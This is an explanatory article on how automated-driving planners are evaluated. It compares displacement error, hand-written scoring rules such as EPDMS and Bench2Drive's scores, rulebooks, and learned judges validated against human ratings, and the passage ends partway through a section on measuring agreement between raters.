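# Learned judges for automated driving: the case for replacing hand-written rules, and how the judges themselves are validated

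## What is being judged when a self-driving system is evaluated

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. The British standards body BSI's definition, *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2022), adds that the system must be able to do this "on a sustained basis", which excludes features such as automatic emergency braking that act only briefly. Companies that build these systems must repeatedly decide whether the driving they produce is acceptable. There is far too much driving for people to watch, so software makes most of those decisions. This software has consisted mainly of hand-written rules, for which people choose what to measure and set a threshold, such as a maximum distance from the lane centre. Since 2025, researchers have proposed replacing or steering these rules with learned judges, which are models trained on human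 judgements of driving.

The planner is the part of an ADS that decides where the vehicle should go next. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), the planner receives images from several cameras, the vehicle's speed and recent motion, and a command to go left, straight or right at a junction. It outputs a trajectory for the next four seconds. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark, defines a trajectory as a sequence of future poses, where a pose is the vehicle's position and the direction it faces. Each pose is assigned to a moment in time, so a trajectory specifies the vehicle's speed as well as its path. The word can also refer to a path the vehicle has already driven.

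An evaluator takes in a trajectory and a record of the scene, which includes sensor logs, the positions of other road users and usually a map. It may have information that the planner lacked. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by a driving-research group, describes an example planner in the simulator AlpaSim that drives from camera images alone, with maps used only to calculate its scores. The evaluator outputs a pass or fail, a score (often between 0 and 1), or a preference for one of two trajectories in the same scene. Setting a threshold turns a score into a pass or fail, but a preference can't be converted this way because the better of two trajectories may still be bad.

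### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop evaluation scores a planned trajectory against a recorded scene. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. Closed-loop evaluation lets the system drive in a simulation where each action changes what it meets next. Suppose a planner drifts 30 cm towards the kerb. An open-loop test records the error, then starts the next scene with the car back in the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the planner has to continue from 30 cm nearer the kerb, and small errors can accumulate until the car crashes.

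Researchers generally treat closed-loop results as the better evidence, but open-loop tests are orders of magnitude faster and almost perfectly repeatable. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that closed-loop testing on the simulator CARLA takes hours of computing per model, and that the results vary a good deal from one run to the next.

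Several benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. In the first version of NAVSIM, the planner produces a single four-second plan from real sensor data, which is then played out on a simplified overhead view while the other traffic follows its recorded course. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based scoring. NAVSIM v2 adds a second stage, with artificial camera images from positions near the end of the first plan, to test whether the planner can recover after leaving the human driver's path. Its rule-based score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Bench2Drive and AlpaSim are fully closed-loop. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA with traffic that reacts, and AlpaSim generates photorealistic sensor images as the car moves.

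Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners differently, and a better scoring formula would remove only some of the causes. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists four. Open-loop tests put the planner only in situations that a human driver got into, whereas in closed loop it has to handle the situations its own driving creates. Open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives to what the human did, and they typically lack feedback from other road users. The fourth cause is a weakness of closed-loop tests, whose results depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that turns a trajectory into steering and braking, so a planner can score badly because of flaws in either one.

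### More driving than people can watch

In March, Waymo (2026) reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour, that is 200,000 hours of driving, which would take 5,000 people 40 hours each to watch at normal speed. By August, Waymo reported tens of billions of simulated miles, and every ten billion would take 500 million hours to drive at the same speed. Waymo uses an AI system it calls the Critic to review both real and simulated driving, which frees engineers to work on the most complex cases.

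Human labelling happens on a much smaller scale. For *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a project at the chipmaker Nvidia, people labelled 10,732 segments of driving, which yielded 33,577 two-second windows. These windows cover less than 19 hours of driving, even if none overlap. They come from a collection of more than 300,000 clips of 20 seconds each, or over 1,600 hours. People can set the standard on a sample of this size, but software has to apply it to the rest.

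### Broke a rule, drove unreasonably, or unsafe to release

A robotaxi that briefly crosses into the opposite lane to get round a parked lorry breaks a lane rule, but most drivers would call the manoeuvre reasonable if nothing was coming. To allow for such cases, Cao and colleagues made EPDMS ignore a violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene. Sun and colleagues asked their annotators directly whether the driving followed "reasonable driving practices under the current scene context".

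Neither answer settles whether the system is safe enough to release, which depends on the whole system and all the conditions it will meet. The first global regulations for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, address this kind of safety. Manufacturers must show that their automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

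Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 involved all of these questions. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives two causes, which may have acted together. The automated driving system (ADS) wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or it did not recognise that it was entering a construction zone. The first would be a misjudgement of context, since leaving a lane to avoid a hazard is sometimes right, while the second would be a perception problem. A rule against entering coned-off lanes would flag both faults without distinguishing between them.

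Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars entered another closure, on U.S. Route 101, on 5 November, and that six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The regulator also cited an incident in which a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The company said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

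Waymo's published crash record looks excellent. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This does not contradict the regulator, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways and the comparison therefore has little bearing on how the cars handle a closed freeway lane. Bryan Reimer of MIT also told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so many of those miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists.

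An evaluator of single drives can therefore inform a release decision but cannot make it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate step for that decision. The Critic flags poor driving and checks the fixes in simulation, but the new version goes on the road only after Waymo has used its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo sets out its argument for readiness in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

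### Measuring distance from a human drive

Evaluators of single drives work by distance from a recorded human drive, by hand-written rules, or by a learned judge. Distance is the simplest. Take the planned position p and the human driver's recorded position h at each of T moments, and average the gaps between them:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖

The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between the system's planned path and the path the human driver took, averaged over all the moments compared. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last moment only. Both take little compute and need neither a map nor a list of rules, but using them assumes that what the human did was the only right answer.

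KE:SAI gives an example in which driving off the road gets an ADE about twenty times better than slowing down safely. The recorded car drives at 100 km/h. One planner stays in the lane and slows to 70 km/h, which is safe in this scene, and its ADE is 18.75 m. Another keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road, and its ADE is 0.90 m. The slower car travels 8.33 m/s slower than the recorded one, so it falls another 4.17 m behind every half-second, which averages 18.75 m over eight half-second steps. The swerving car keeps pace with the recording and is never more than 1.8 m away from it. A simplified version of NAVSIM's rule-based score ranks the two correctly, with 0.70 for slowing down and 0 for leaving the road.

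A planner can even achieve low displacement error without camera input. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a dataset that many planning papers used, involve trivial straight driving. *NAVSIM* describes a small network that matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes using only the car's own motion.

These mismatches do not appear to average out over a whole benchmark. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners in both kinds of test and found almost no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop score. Wang and colleagues compared published results for seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with better driving. Seven planners are too few to distinguish −0.36 from zero, so the larger comparison is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues also found a much stronger correlation, 0.90 over eight planners, between NAVSIM's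 rule-based score and closed-loop score, although some planners still ranked differently on the two. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points because its caution made it drive too slowly.

### False passes and false alarms

An evaluator that accepts or rejects drives can make two kinds of error. It can accept bad driving, which is a false pass, or reject acceptable driving, which is a false alarm. The test set of Sun and colleagues has 1,083 clips, and their annotators labeled 23.3% of them failures, or about 252 bad clips and 831 acceptable ones. The table shows how three hypothetical judges might do on such a set.

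| Judge | False passes | Bad clips caught | False alarms | Acceptable clips accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 252 | 0 | 0 | 831 | 76.7% |
| Strict | 50 | 202 | 125 | 706 | 83.8% |
| Lenient | 125 | 127 | 50 | 781 | 83.8% |

The strict and lenient judges have the same accuracy, yet the lenient one lets through two and a half times as much bad driving. A judge that accepts every clip gets more than three quarters of them right. In a real test, Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 as a judge without training it for the task, and at one threshold its accuracy was 76.7%, the same as accepting every clip.

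AUC, short for area under the curve, is the share of pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable drive in which the judge scores the acceptable drive higher, with ties counting half. This test set has 252 × 831 = 209,412 such pairs. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and GPT-5.4 got 48.6%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing judges, but a good AUC doesn't show how many false passes a judge will produce once someone has chosen a threshold.

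In safety work, a false pass is more serious than a false alarm, because a person who reviews a flagged clip can overrule the judge. A false pass usually goes unnoticed, since the point of an automatic judge is that people do not look at what it accepts. *ContinualDrive* (2026) shows how this could affect a release decision. In its experiments, a learned planner went through 12 series of updates, and each time the final version did worse than the starting one on all four closed-loop measures. A gate based on average displacement error would still have approved 6 of the 12. In one run, the error improved by about 1.5 m while a closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. Some of the declines were small. Two variants of the gate approved seven different runs between them, and only three of those had become detectably worse.

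False alarms can create a lot of extra review work in a working fleet, where bad driving is presumably much rarer than in a test set that researchers have filled with hard cases. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 clips is bad, and that the judges in the table keep the same error rates on a million fleet clips. The strict judge would miss about 200 of the 1,000 bad clips and the lenient one about 500. But the strict judge would also reject about 150,000 acceptable clips, compared with 60,000 for the lenient one. To catch the 300 extra failures, someone would have to review about 90,000 more clips of acceptable driving.

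## How hand-written scoring rules work and where they misjudge

A benchmark usually has several hand-written rules but needs a single score, so its designers have to decide how much each rule counts. EPDMS, the score of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark, combines nine checks on a four-second trajectory. Four of them multiply the score, and the other five go into a weighted average:

EPDMS = (NC · DAC · DDC · TLC) × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

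| Check | What it measures | Possible values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Whether the car causes a collision | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplies |
| Drivable area (DAC) | Whether any part of the car leaves the drivable area | 0, 1 | Multiplies |
| Driving direction (DDC) | Whether the car drives against the direction of its lane | 0, ½, 1 | Multiplies |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | Whether the car crosses a stop line on red | 0, 1 | Multiplies |
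| Ego progress (EP) | Distance covered, relative to a reference planner | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Whether a crash would be close if everyone kept their current velocity | 0, 1 | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | Whether the car stays near the lane centre | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | Whether recent and planned motion together stay within human limits | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |
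| Extended comfort (EC) | Whether the car's motion stays consistent between paired plans | 0, 1 | Weight 2 |

The weights come from Cao and colleagues, and *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new planner, defines the individual checks. A zero on any multiplying check makes the whole score zero, however good the rest of the drive was. Hitting a static object such as a traffic cone halves the score. NAVSIM v2 then multiplies the score for the original scene by an average score for the artificial scenes that follow it, so 0.9 on the first plan and 0.6 on the later ones gives 0.54.

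*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a learned judge as an alternative to EPDMS, explains that a car fails the EPDMS lane-keeping check if it is more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for more than 2 seconds. A car that stays 0.49 m off centre for all four seconds therefore passes, while one that is 0.51 m off for 2.1 seconds fails. According to NAVSIM's documentation, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, the check does not apply at intersections, where the centrelines on the map often do not match the road markings.

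Progress is the only one of the five averaged checks that allows partial credit:

EP = min(1, distance the car covers / distance the reference planner covers)

The reference is PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that knows the map and the exact positions of other road users. The benchmark discards the ratio if PDM-Closed covers less than 5 m, because the ratio would be unstable. PDM-Closed is a rather crude standard for progress. It had the highest overall score, 56.6 out of 100, on the leaderboard that Cao and colleagues published in March 2026, but it scored only 36 on extended comfort in the original scenes and 30 in the artificial ones.

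### Going round a stopped vehicle

Suppose a vehicle has stopped at the edge of the lane. One car moves 0.8 m to the left for three seconds to leave room. It loses the 2 points for lane keeping but no others, so it scores 14/16, or 0.875. A second car stays in the lane and slows down, covering only 70% of the reference distance. It loses 1.5 of the 5 points for progress and scores 14.5/16, or 0.906. EPDMS ranks the second car higher, although most people would prefer the first car's driving. Song and colleagues show a real NAVSIM scene of this kind.

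Failing lane keeping lowers the score by 2/16, the same as losing 40% of the progress. Staying in the lane therefore scores higher unless the car covers less than 60% of the reference distance. If the manoeuvre takes the car far enough into the oncoming lane to halve the driving-direction check, its score drops to 0.44, while a car that stopped behind the obstacle and made no progress would still get 11/16, or 0.69, if it passed the other checks. Different weights would move the 60% threshold, but leaving the lane would still be penalised equally with or without a good reason.

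Song and colleagues also scored the drives of the human operators who recorded the NAVSIM data. These were trained drivers, so a score that matched expert judgement should rate them as nearly perfect. The drivers averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. On the test scenes, progress and lane keeping had the lowest of the nine averages, both 0.87, while collision, drivable area, direction and time to collision all rounded to 1.00. Progress took about 4 points out of 100 off the human score and lane keeping took off less than 2, because progress has a larger weight. Traffic lights averaged 0.97 but took off almost 3 points, because that check multiplies the rest of the score.

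A human score below 1 doesn't prove that the rule is wrong, because trained drivers can drive more slowly than necessary. *DriveCritic* reports that its main author compared cautious human drives with faster alternatives and preferred the human drive in only about 60% of the pairs. Low progress was sometimes a fault and sometimes good judgement, and the ratio does not distinguish between them.

### Ignoring violations that the human also committed

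Cao and colleagues added a human filter to EPDMS to deal with justified violations and wrong labels. If the human driver scored 0 on a check in the same scene, the filter gives the planner a 1 on that check. Otherwise, the planner keeps its own score. Song and colleagues use a formula that leaves out this filter.

If the human driver also left the lane to pass the stopped vehicle, the filter ranks the two cars correctly. Both get full marks for lane keeping, so the car that passes scores 1 and the one that hesitates still scores 0.906. Applied to the averages from the test scenes, the filter would raise the human score from 0.90 to about 0.95. Most of the remaining loss is in the progress score. The filter changes only scores of exactly 0, so a human driver who covers 70% of the reference distance still gets 0.7. The filter also skips extended comfort and the artificial second-stage scenes,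 as *WA-JEPA* explains.

The filter doesn't account for why the human broke a rule. In a scene where the driver moved left to avoid an obstacle, a planner that drifts right for no reason also gets full marks for lane keeping. If the human ran a red light, the planner isn't penalized for running it either. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". The filter also brings back some of the dependence on a single human drive that made displacement error a poor measure. A planner that sensibly goes round a vehicle still loses points if the human waited behind it.

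For a time, the official code didn't even apply the filter correctly. It changed the scores of the individual checks but calculated the final result from older values, so a planner could show full marks on every filtered check and still lose points for them. NAVSIM's changelog records a fix on 29 September 2025. *WA-JEPA* lists results from before and after the correction, and the differences are large compared with the gaps between planners:

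| Planner | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 86.7 | 90.1 |
| DriveFuture | 86.4 | 89.9 |
| CoWorld-VLA | 86.2 | 90.0 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |

DriveFuture and CoWorld-VLA swapped ranks. Comparing DiffusionDriveV2's new score with SparseDriveV2's old one would also have put the weaker planner first. These results come from a different set of scenes than the public leaderboard, which is one reason they are so much higher than 56.6. Cao and colleagues discourage self-reported scores like these because small differences in setup, such as a newer version of numpy (a standard numerical library), can change them.

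Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that such numerical differences can cause the filter to give planners undeserved credit. NAVSIM processes the planner's trajectory and the human's with the same code before it scores them. In a fresh installation following the public instructions, part of this code became unstable on a diagnostic set of 32 scenes, and the problem depended on the versions of the software libraries. When the error makes the human drive fail a check, the filter gives the planner credit for that check, even if the planner ignores other road users. Wei and colleagues recommend testing whether deliberately blind planners score well on the benchmark, and reporting how often the filter overrides a result.

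### A comfort score that rewards standing still

The closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive has a simpler main score. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, according to Wang and colleagues' comparison of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes its route scores 60, which is higher than the 50 given to a car that stops halfway without hitting anything.

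Bench2Drive reports comfort separately from its driving score. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), who propose the planning method CLAP-AD, found a correlation of −0.73 between the two scores across twenty published methods, so methods with higher driving scores tended to have lower comfort scores. The method with the highest comfort score, 51.5, had a driving score of 30.5. The methods with the highest driving scores had comfort scores of around 20.

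One explanation is that Bench2Drive took its comfort thresholds from nuPlan, an earlier benchmark whose developers fitted limits on acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to ordinary human driving. Bench2Drive consists of difficult situations in which a car should often brake hard or swerve, and doing so will exceed those limits. A slight excess in one quantity also counts as much as a large one.

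*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) re-ran eight models on all 220 routes and found several mistakes in the code, in addition to the problem with the thresholds. The code assumed the wrong sampling rate, which put the jerk values off by a factor of two. It also read degrees as radians, which made turning rates 57 times too large, and compared turning rates with a limit meant for turning acceleration. As a result, almost any segment in which the car was moving counted as uncomfortable.

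Standing still, by contrast, always counted as comfortable. Bench2Drive splits each drive into one-second segments and reports the share that pass, so a car stuck at a junction keeps adding comfortable segments. Across the eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. Fixing the code reduced this to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 sections of equal length, so that standing still added no sections, and the correlation fell to 0.06. They kept nuPlan's thresholds throughout, so the thresholds can't have been the main reason the score rewarded standing still.

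| Model | Driving score | Time stationary | Original comfort | Repaired comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 46.2 | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 37.6 | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| Orion | 75.3 | 23.1% | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 |

Orion went from the second-lowest comfort score of the eight models to the highest. The repair also weakened the apparent conflict between comfort and good driving. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two scores went from −0.73 to −0.42. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues could no longer detect a conflict when they compared models at the same speed relative to traffic, though eight models are too few to rule out a weaker one. The repair did not change the limits, which were fitted to everyday driving, so it remains unclear whether they are right for an emergency stop.

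*Comfortably Stuck* also describes a fault that affects the main driving score. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides a planner's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off, UniAD's score on ten test routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. Under the default settings, a car that used no camera input, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next route point scored 48.6. The scoring formula was the same in every case, so much of UniAD's original score came from the benchmark's own steering.

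### The case for keeping rules

People found all of these faults by reading code and recalculating scores, which is a strong argument in favour of rules. Anyone who has kept the logs from a Bench2Drive run can calculate the corrected comfort score without rerunning the simulation. A learned judge with the same bias towards stationary cars would have no single line of code to correct.

With hand-written rules, readers can also see where a score came from. Adding CLAP-AD, the planning method of Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, raised one planner's EPDMS from 31.9 to 38.0. The individual checks show that, in the artificial scenes, the collision score rose from 79.9 to 90.3 while progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8, so the car became safer partly by covering less distance. Readers who think this is a bad trade can disagree with the weights and still use the measurements.

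A rule can also measure a gap to the centimetre if the positions are accurate, and it gives the same answer every time unless the software changes. This helps when judging collisions and road boundaries, where a few centimetres matter and context rarely excuses a violation. EPDMS has spread beyond research benchmarks, and the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documents a version for its open-source driving software.

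The evidence that EPDMS predicts closed-loop performance is good but has important gaps. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two-stage score and nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. They had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan does not support these checks in closed loop, so the comparison did not test the lane-keeping rule that penalises going round a stopped vehicle. nuPlan's closed-loop score is also made of hand-written rules, so the correlation measures how well two sets of rules agree, not how well either matches human judgement.

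Developers can add a rule when they find one missing. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) noticed that EPDMS's progress check does not explicitly measure whether a car follows its route instructions. When they gave planners at an intersection a different command from the one the human driver had followed, the planners ignored it more than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues added a pass-or-fail check for following the command. This works because the requirement is easy to state. "Leave the lane only when there is a good reason" is much harder to turn into a check, and Aghajanzadeh and colleagues accept that some complicated manoeuvres may not allow one. They recommend explicit scoring mainly for strict requirements, such as stopping at a red light or keeping a safe distance.

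### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

The strongest alternative that keeps explicit rules is a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced rulebooks. Each rule has a violation score that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that crosses 1 m into the next lane has a violation score of 1 m for lane keeping.

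The ranking doesn't have to place all the rules in a single order. One rule can outrank another, or the two can be equally important or incomparable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives protecting property and protecting animals as an example of incomparable rules. In this framework, a weighted average like the one in EPDMS treats all its rules as equally important.

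*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two trajectories by the most important rule that each one breaks. The trajectory whose most important broken rule has the lower priority is better. If those rules have the same priority, the trajectory with the smaller violation is better. In one of the paper's examples, two trajectories break equally important rules with maximum violation scores of 0.1 and 0.4, so the trajectory with 0.1 is better.

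This lets designers excuse going round an obstacle without also excusing aimless drifting. The 2019 paper includes a blockage rule, which a trajectory breaks if an obstacle is in its way. If designers rank this rule above lane keeping, a car that leaves its lane to go round a parked lorry is better than one that breaks the blockage rule by heading straight for it. On an empty road, no trajectory breaks the blockage rule, so a car that drifts out of its lane is worse than one that stays in it. The comparison doesn't require weights or a recording of what a human did. A rulebook can also rank bad outcomes by severity, whereas EPDMS gives 0 to any at-fault collision with another vehicle, whether it is a light scrape or a high-speed crash.

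The hesitant car that covers 70% of the reference distance is harder to deal with, because nothing is blocking it. Ranking progress above lane keeping would favour the car that goes round, but it would also justify leaving the lane to gain 1% more progress, because a strict ranking can't weigh the size of a gain on one rule against a loss on another. The designers could ignore small losses of progress, but they would then have to choose another threshold. If they made the two rules equal, they would again have to decide how much of one to trade for the other.

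Someone also has to write a working check for each rule. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules. Some have clear limits, such as a maximum jerk of 5 m/s³, but the rules for choosing the right lane and using turn signals are placeholders that no trajectory can violate. Other rules measure how closely the car follows the recorded human drive, so they can penalise valid alternatives just as displacement error does.

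Even with good checks, one ranking of rules is unlikely to suit every scene. The benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) sorts its rules into groups that include safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. It offers its rankings of these groups only as baselines, because different driving situations need different priorities. *ScenicRules* also proposes using data to adjust the order, so the rules would stay explicit but their priorities would be partly learned.

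## How human ratings of driving are collected and how far they can be trusted

Developers usually test a learned judge against the same kind of human verdicts they trained it on, so a mistake that raters consistently make ends up in both the judge and the test.

### From driving logs to a score out of ten

Waymo filtered its driving logs heavily before collecting human ratings for its public dataset of rare driving situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which has 4,021 segments of driving, with ratings for the 479 validation segments and for a hidden test set. To find the segments, software searched the logs for 11 categories of scene, such as construction zones, debris and vehicles cutting in. In a case study covering 6.39 million miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed those scenes and kept 30% of them, which left about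 0.03% of the original driving.

Next, a labeller watches the segment, works out what the right decision was, and picks the critical moment, the frame where the need for that decision becomes visible. The instructions ask for a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, and for a written reason for the choice. The trajectories to be rated all start from that frame, so picking a frame one second later may leave hard braking as the only good option.

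A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 different five-second trajectories from that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and picks a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three of these to score. At least one has to be good driving, and the others should handle the scene differently and may be worse. Raters can't score the best manoeuvre if the model didn't generate it.

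Raters start each trajectory at 10 points and subtract 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. The deductions add up, and raters can take off more when a trajectory has several faults. The best of the three trajectories never scores below 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory.

These deductions are coarse. The safety criterion covers both near misses and collisions, so a rater who applied the deductions literally would give 8 to a trajectory whose only fault is a collision. A trajectory that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress would also get 8. Raters presumably mark collisions down further, but then the score depends on their discretion rather than the published scheme.

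### The Rater Feedback Score

A new planner's trajectory will rarely match any of the three rated trajectories exactly. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives it the rating of a trajectory that it stays close to. Each rated trajectory has a trust region, a rectangle that sets how far away the planned position may be after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds. If the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more, the planned position may be up to 1.0 m to the side and 4.0 m ahead or behind at 3 seconds, and up to 1.8 m and 7.2 m at 5 seconds. These limits shrink at lower speeds, reaching half these values below 1.4 m/s.

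Outside the trust region, the score decays:

score = r × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here r is the human rating, and d measures how far the planned position is from the rated one. The sideways and lengthwise distances are each divided by the limit for that direction, and d is the larger result. At each of the two times, the planner's score is the highest of its scores against the three rated trajectories. Xu and colleagues average the two scores and raise any average below 4 to 4.

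Suppose that after 3 seconds, a fast-moving car's plan is 1.5 m to the side of a trajectory rated 8 and far from the other two. The limit is 1.0 m, so d is 1.5 and the score is 8 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.5. At 5 seconds, the gap is 2.7 m and the limit is 1.8 m, so d and the score are unchanged. The floor raises the average score from 2.5 to 4.

Outside the trust region, the score decays so steeply that it reaches its floor of 4 almost at once. At 3 seconds, a planner 1.3 m from a trajectory rated 8 already scores 4, though it is only 30 cm outside the trust region. A planner that keeps 1.5 m further from a parked car than the rated trajectory did can therefore get the same 4 as one that swerves into oncoming traffic. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a planner gets the floor score for turning right when all three rated trajectories turn left. Even a planner that exactly copies a trajectory rated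 1 gets 4, so the score doesn't distinguish driving that raters considered terrible from driving that nobody rated.

Inside the trust region, the direction of an error does not affect the score. A car that passes 0.9 m closer to a cyclist than the rated trajectory gets the same score as one that passes 0.9 m further away. The car's position at any time other than 3 and 5 seconds also has no effect on the score.

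Papers don't all describe the same calculation. *NTR* (2026), a paper about a planner, applies the floor at each time separately and uses the nearest rated trajectory rather than the best-scoring one. Suppose the car in the example is still only 1.5 m to the side at 5 seconds, which is within the limit and earns the full 8. Xu and colleagues' method gives (2.5 + 8) / 2 = 5.3, while the *NTR* method gives (4 + 8) / 2 = 6.0.

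### Does a higher score mean better driving?

To validate the score, Xu and colleagues changed one planner in steps that they assumed would make it drive better. As they expected, the score rose each time, from 7.14 for the baseline to 7.22 after training on WOD-E2E, 7.30 after adding more cameras, and 7.39 after sampling several answers for each scene. But the experiment has no separate measure of driving quality to confirm their assumption. The results also don't show whether the planner made fewer dangerous mistakes or just followed good trajectories a little more closely.

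They also found only a mild relation between RFS and average displacement error across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard. WayNet had one of the best displacement errors but a much lower RFS than most, while HMVLM had one of the best RFS results despite a poor displacement error. This is encouraging because displacement error has known faults, but the disagreement can't show which measure is right.

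*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drives themselves score only 8.13 on the validation set. Its planner scored 8.12 there even before it was trained directly on the score. Waymo's software was driving in some of the recordings, so 8.13 is not purely a human standard. By October 2026, the best published result on the hidden test set was 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). The two sets contain different scenes, so this doesn't prove that the planner has surpassed the recorded drives. Planners may now handle rare scenes as well as the recorded drivers did, or the score may not capture the planners' faults.

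In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found many such faults. For 151 of the validation scenes, they asked people whether a planner's trajectory added any threat absent from the recorded drive. Among the trajectories in the highest RFS band, 40% did. In one scene, the recorded car yields to a cyclist but the planner does not. The planner still gets an RFS of 10 because it follows a trajectory that also doesn't yield and that Waymo's raters had given a 10.

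The annotators had instructions to count possible future hazards, and they treated the recorded drive as the baseline, so the 40% is not a rate of dangerous driving. But the cyclist scene is a problem for any judge trained on such ratings, because one group of people gave full marks to a trajectory that another group considered a collision threat.

### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of drives on which two raters give the same verdict. This can be misleading, because raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

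κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each reject 20 of 100 drives and agree on 86. If they had given their verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would both accept 64% of drives and both reject 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

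Now suppose each rater rejects only 5 of the 100 drives, with no overlap. They still agree on 90 drives, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. The low value is appropriate here because the raters don't agree on a single bad drive. But when failures are this rare, changing a few verdicts can also change kappa a lot, so a study should report the raw agreement and the number of rejections as well.

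Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

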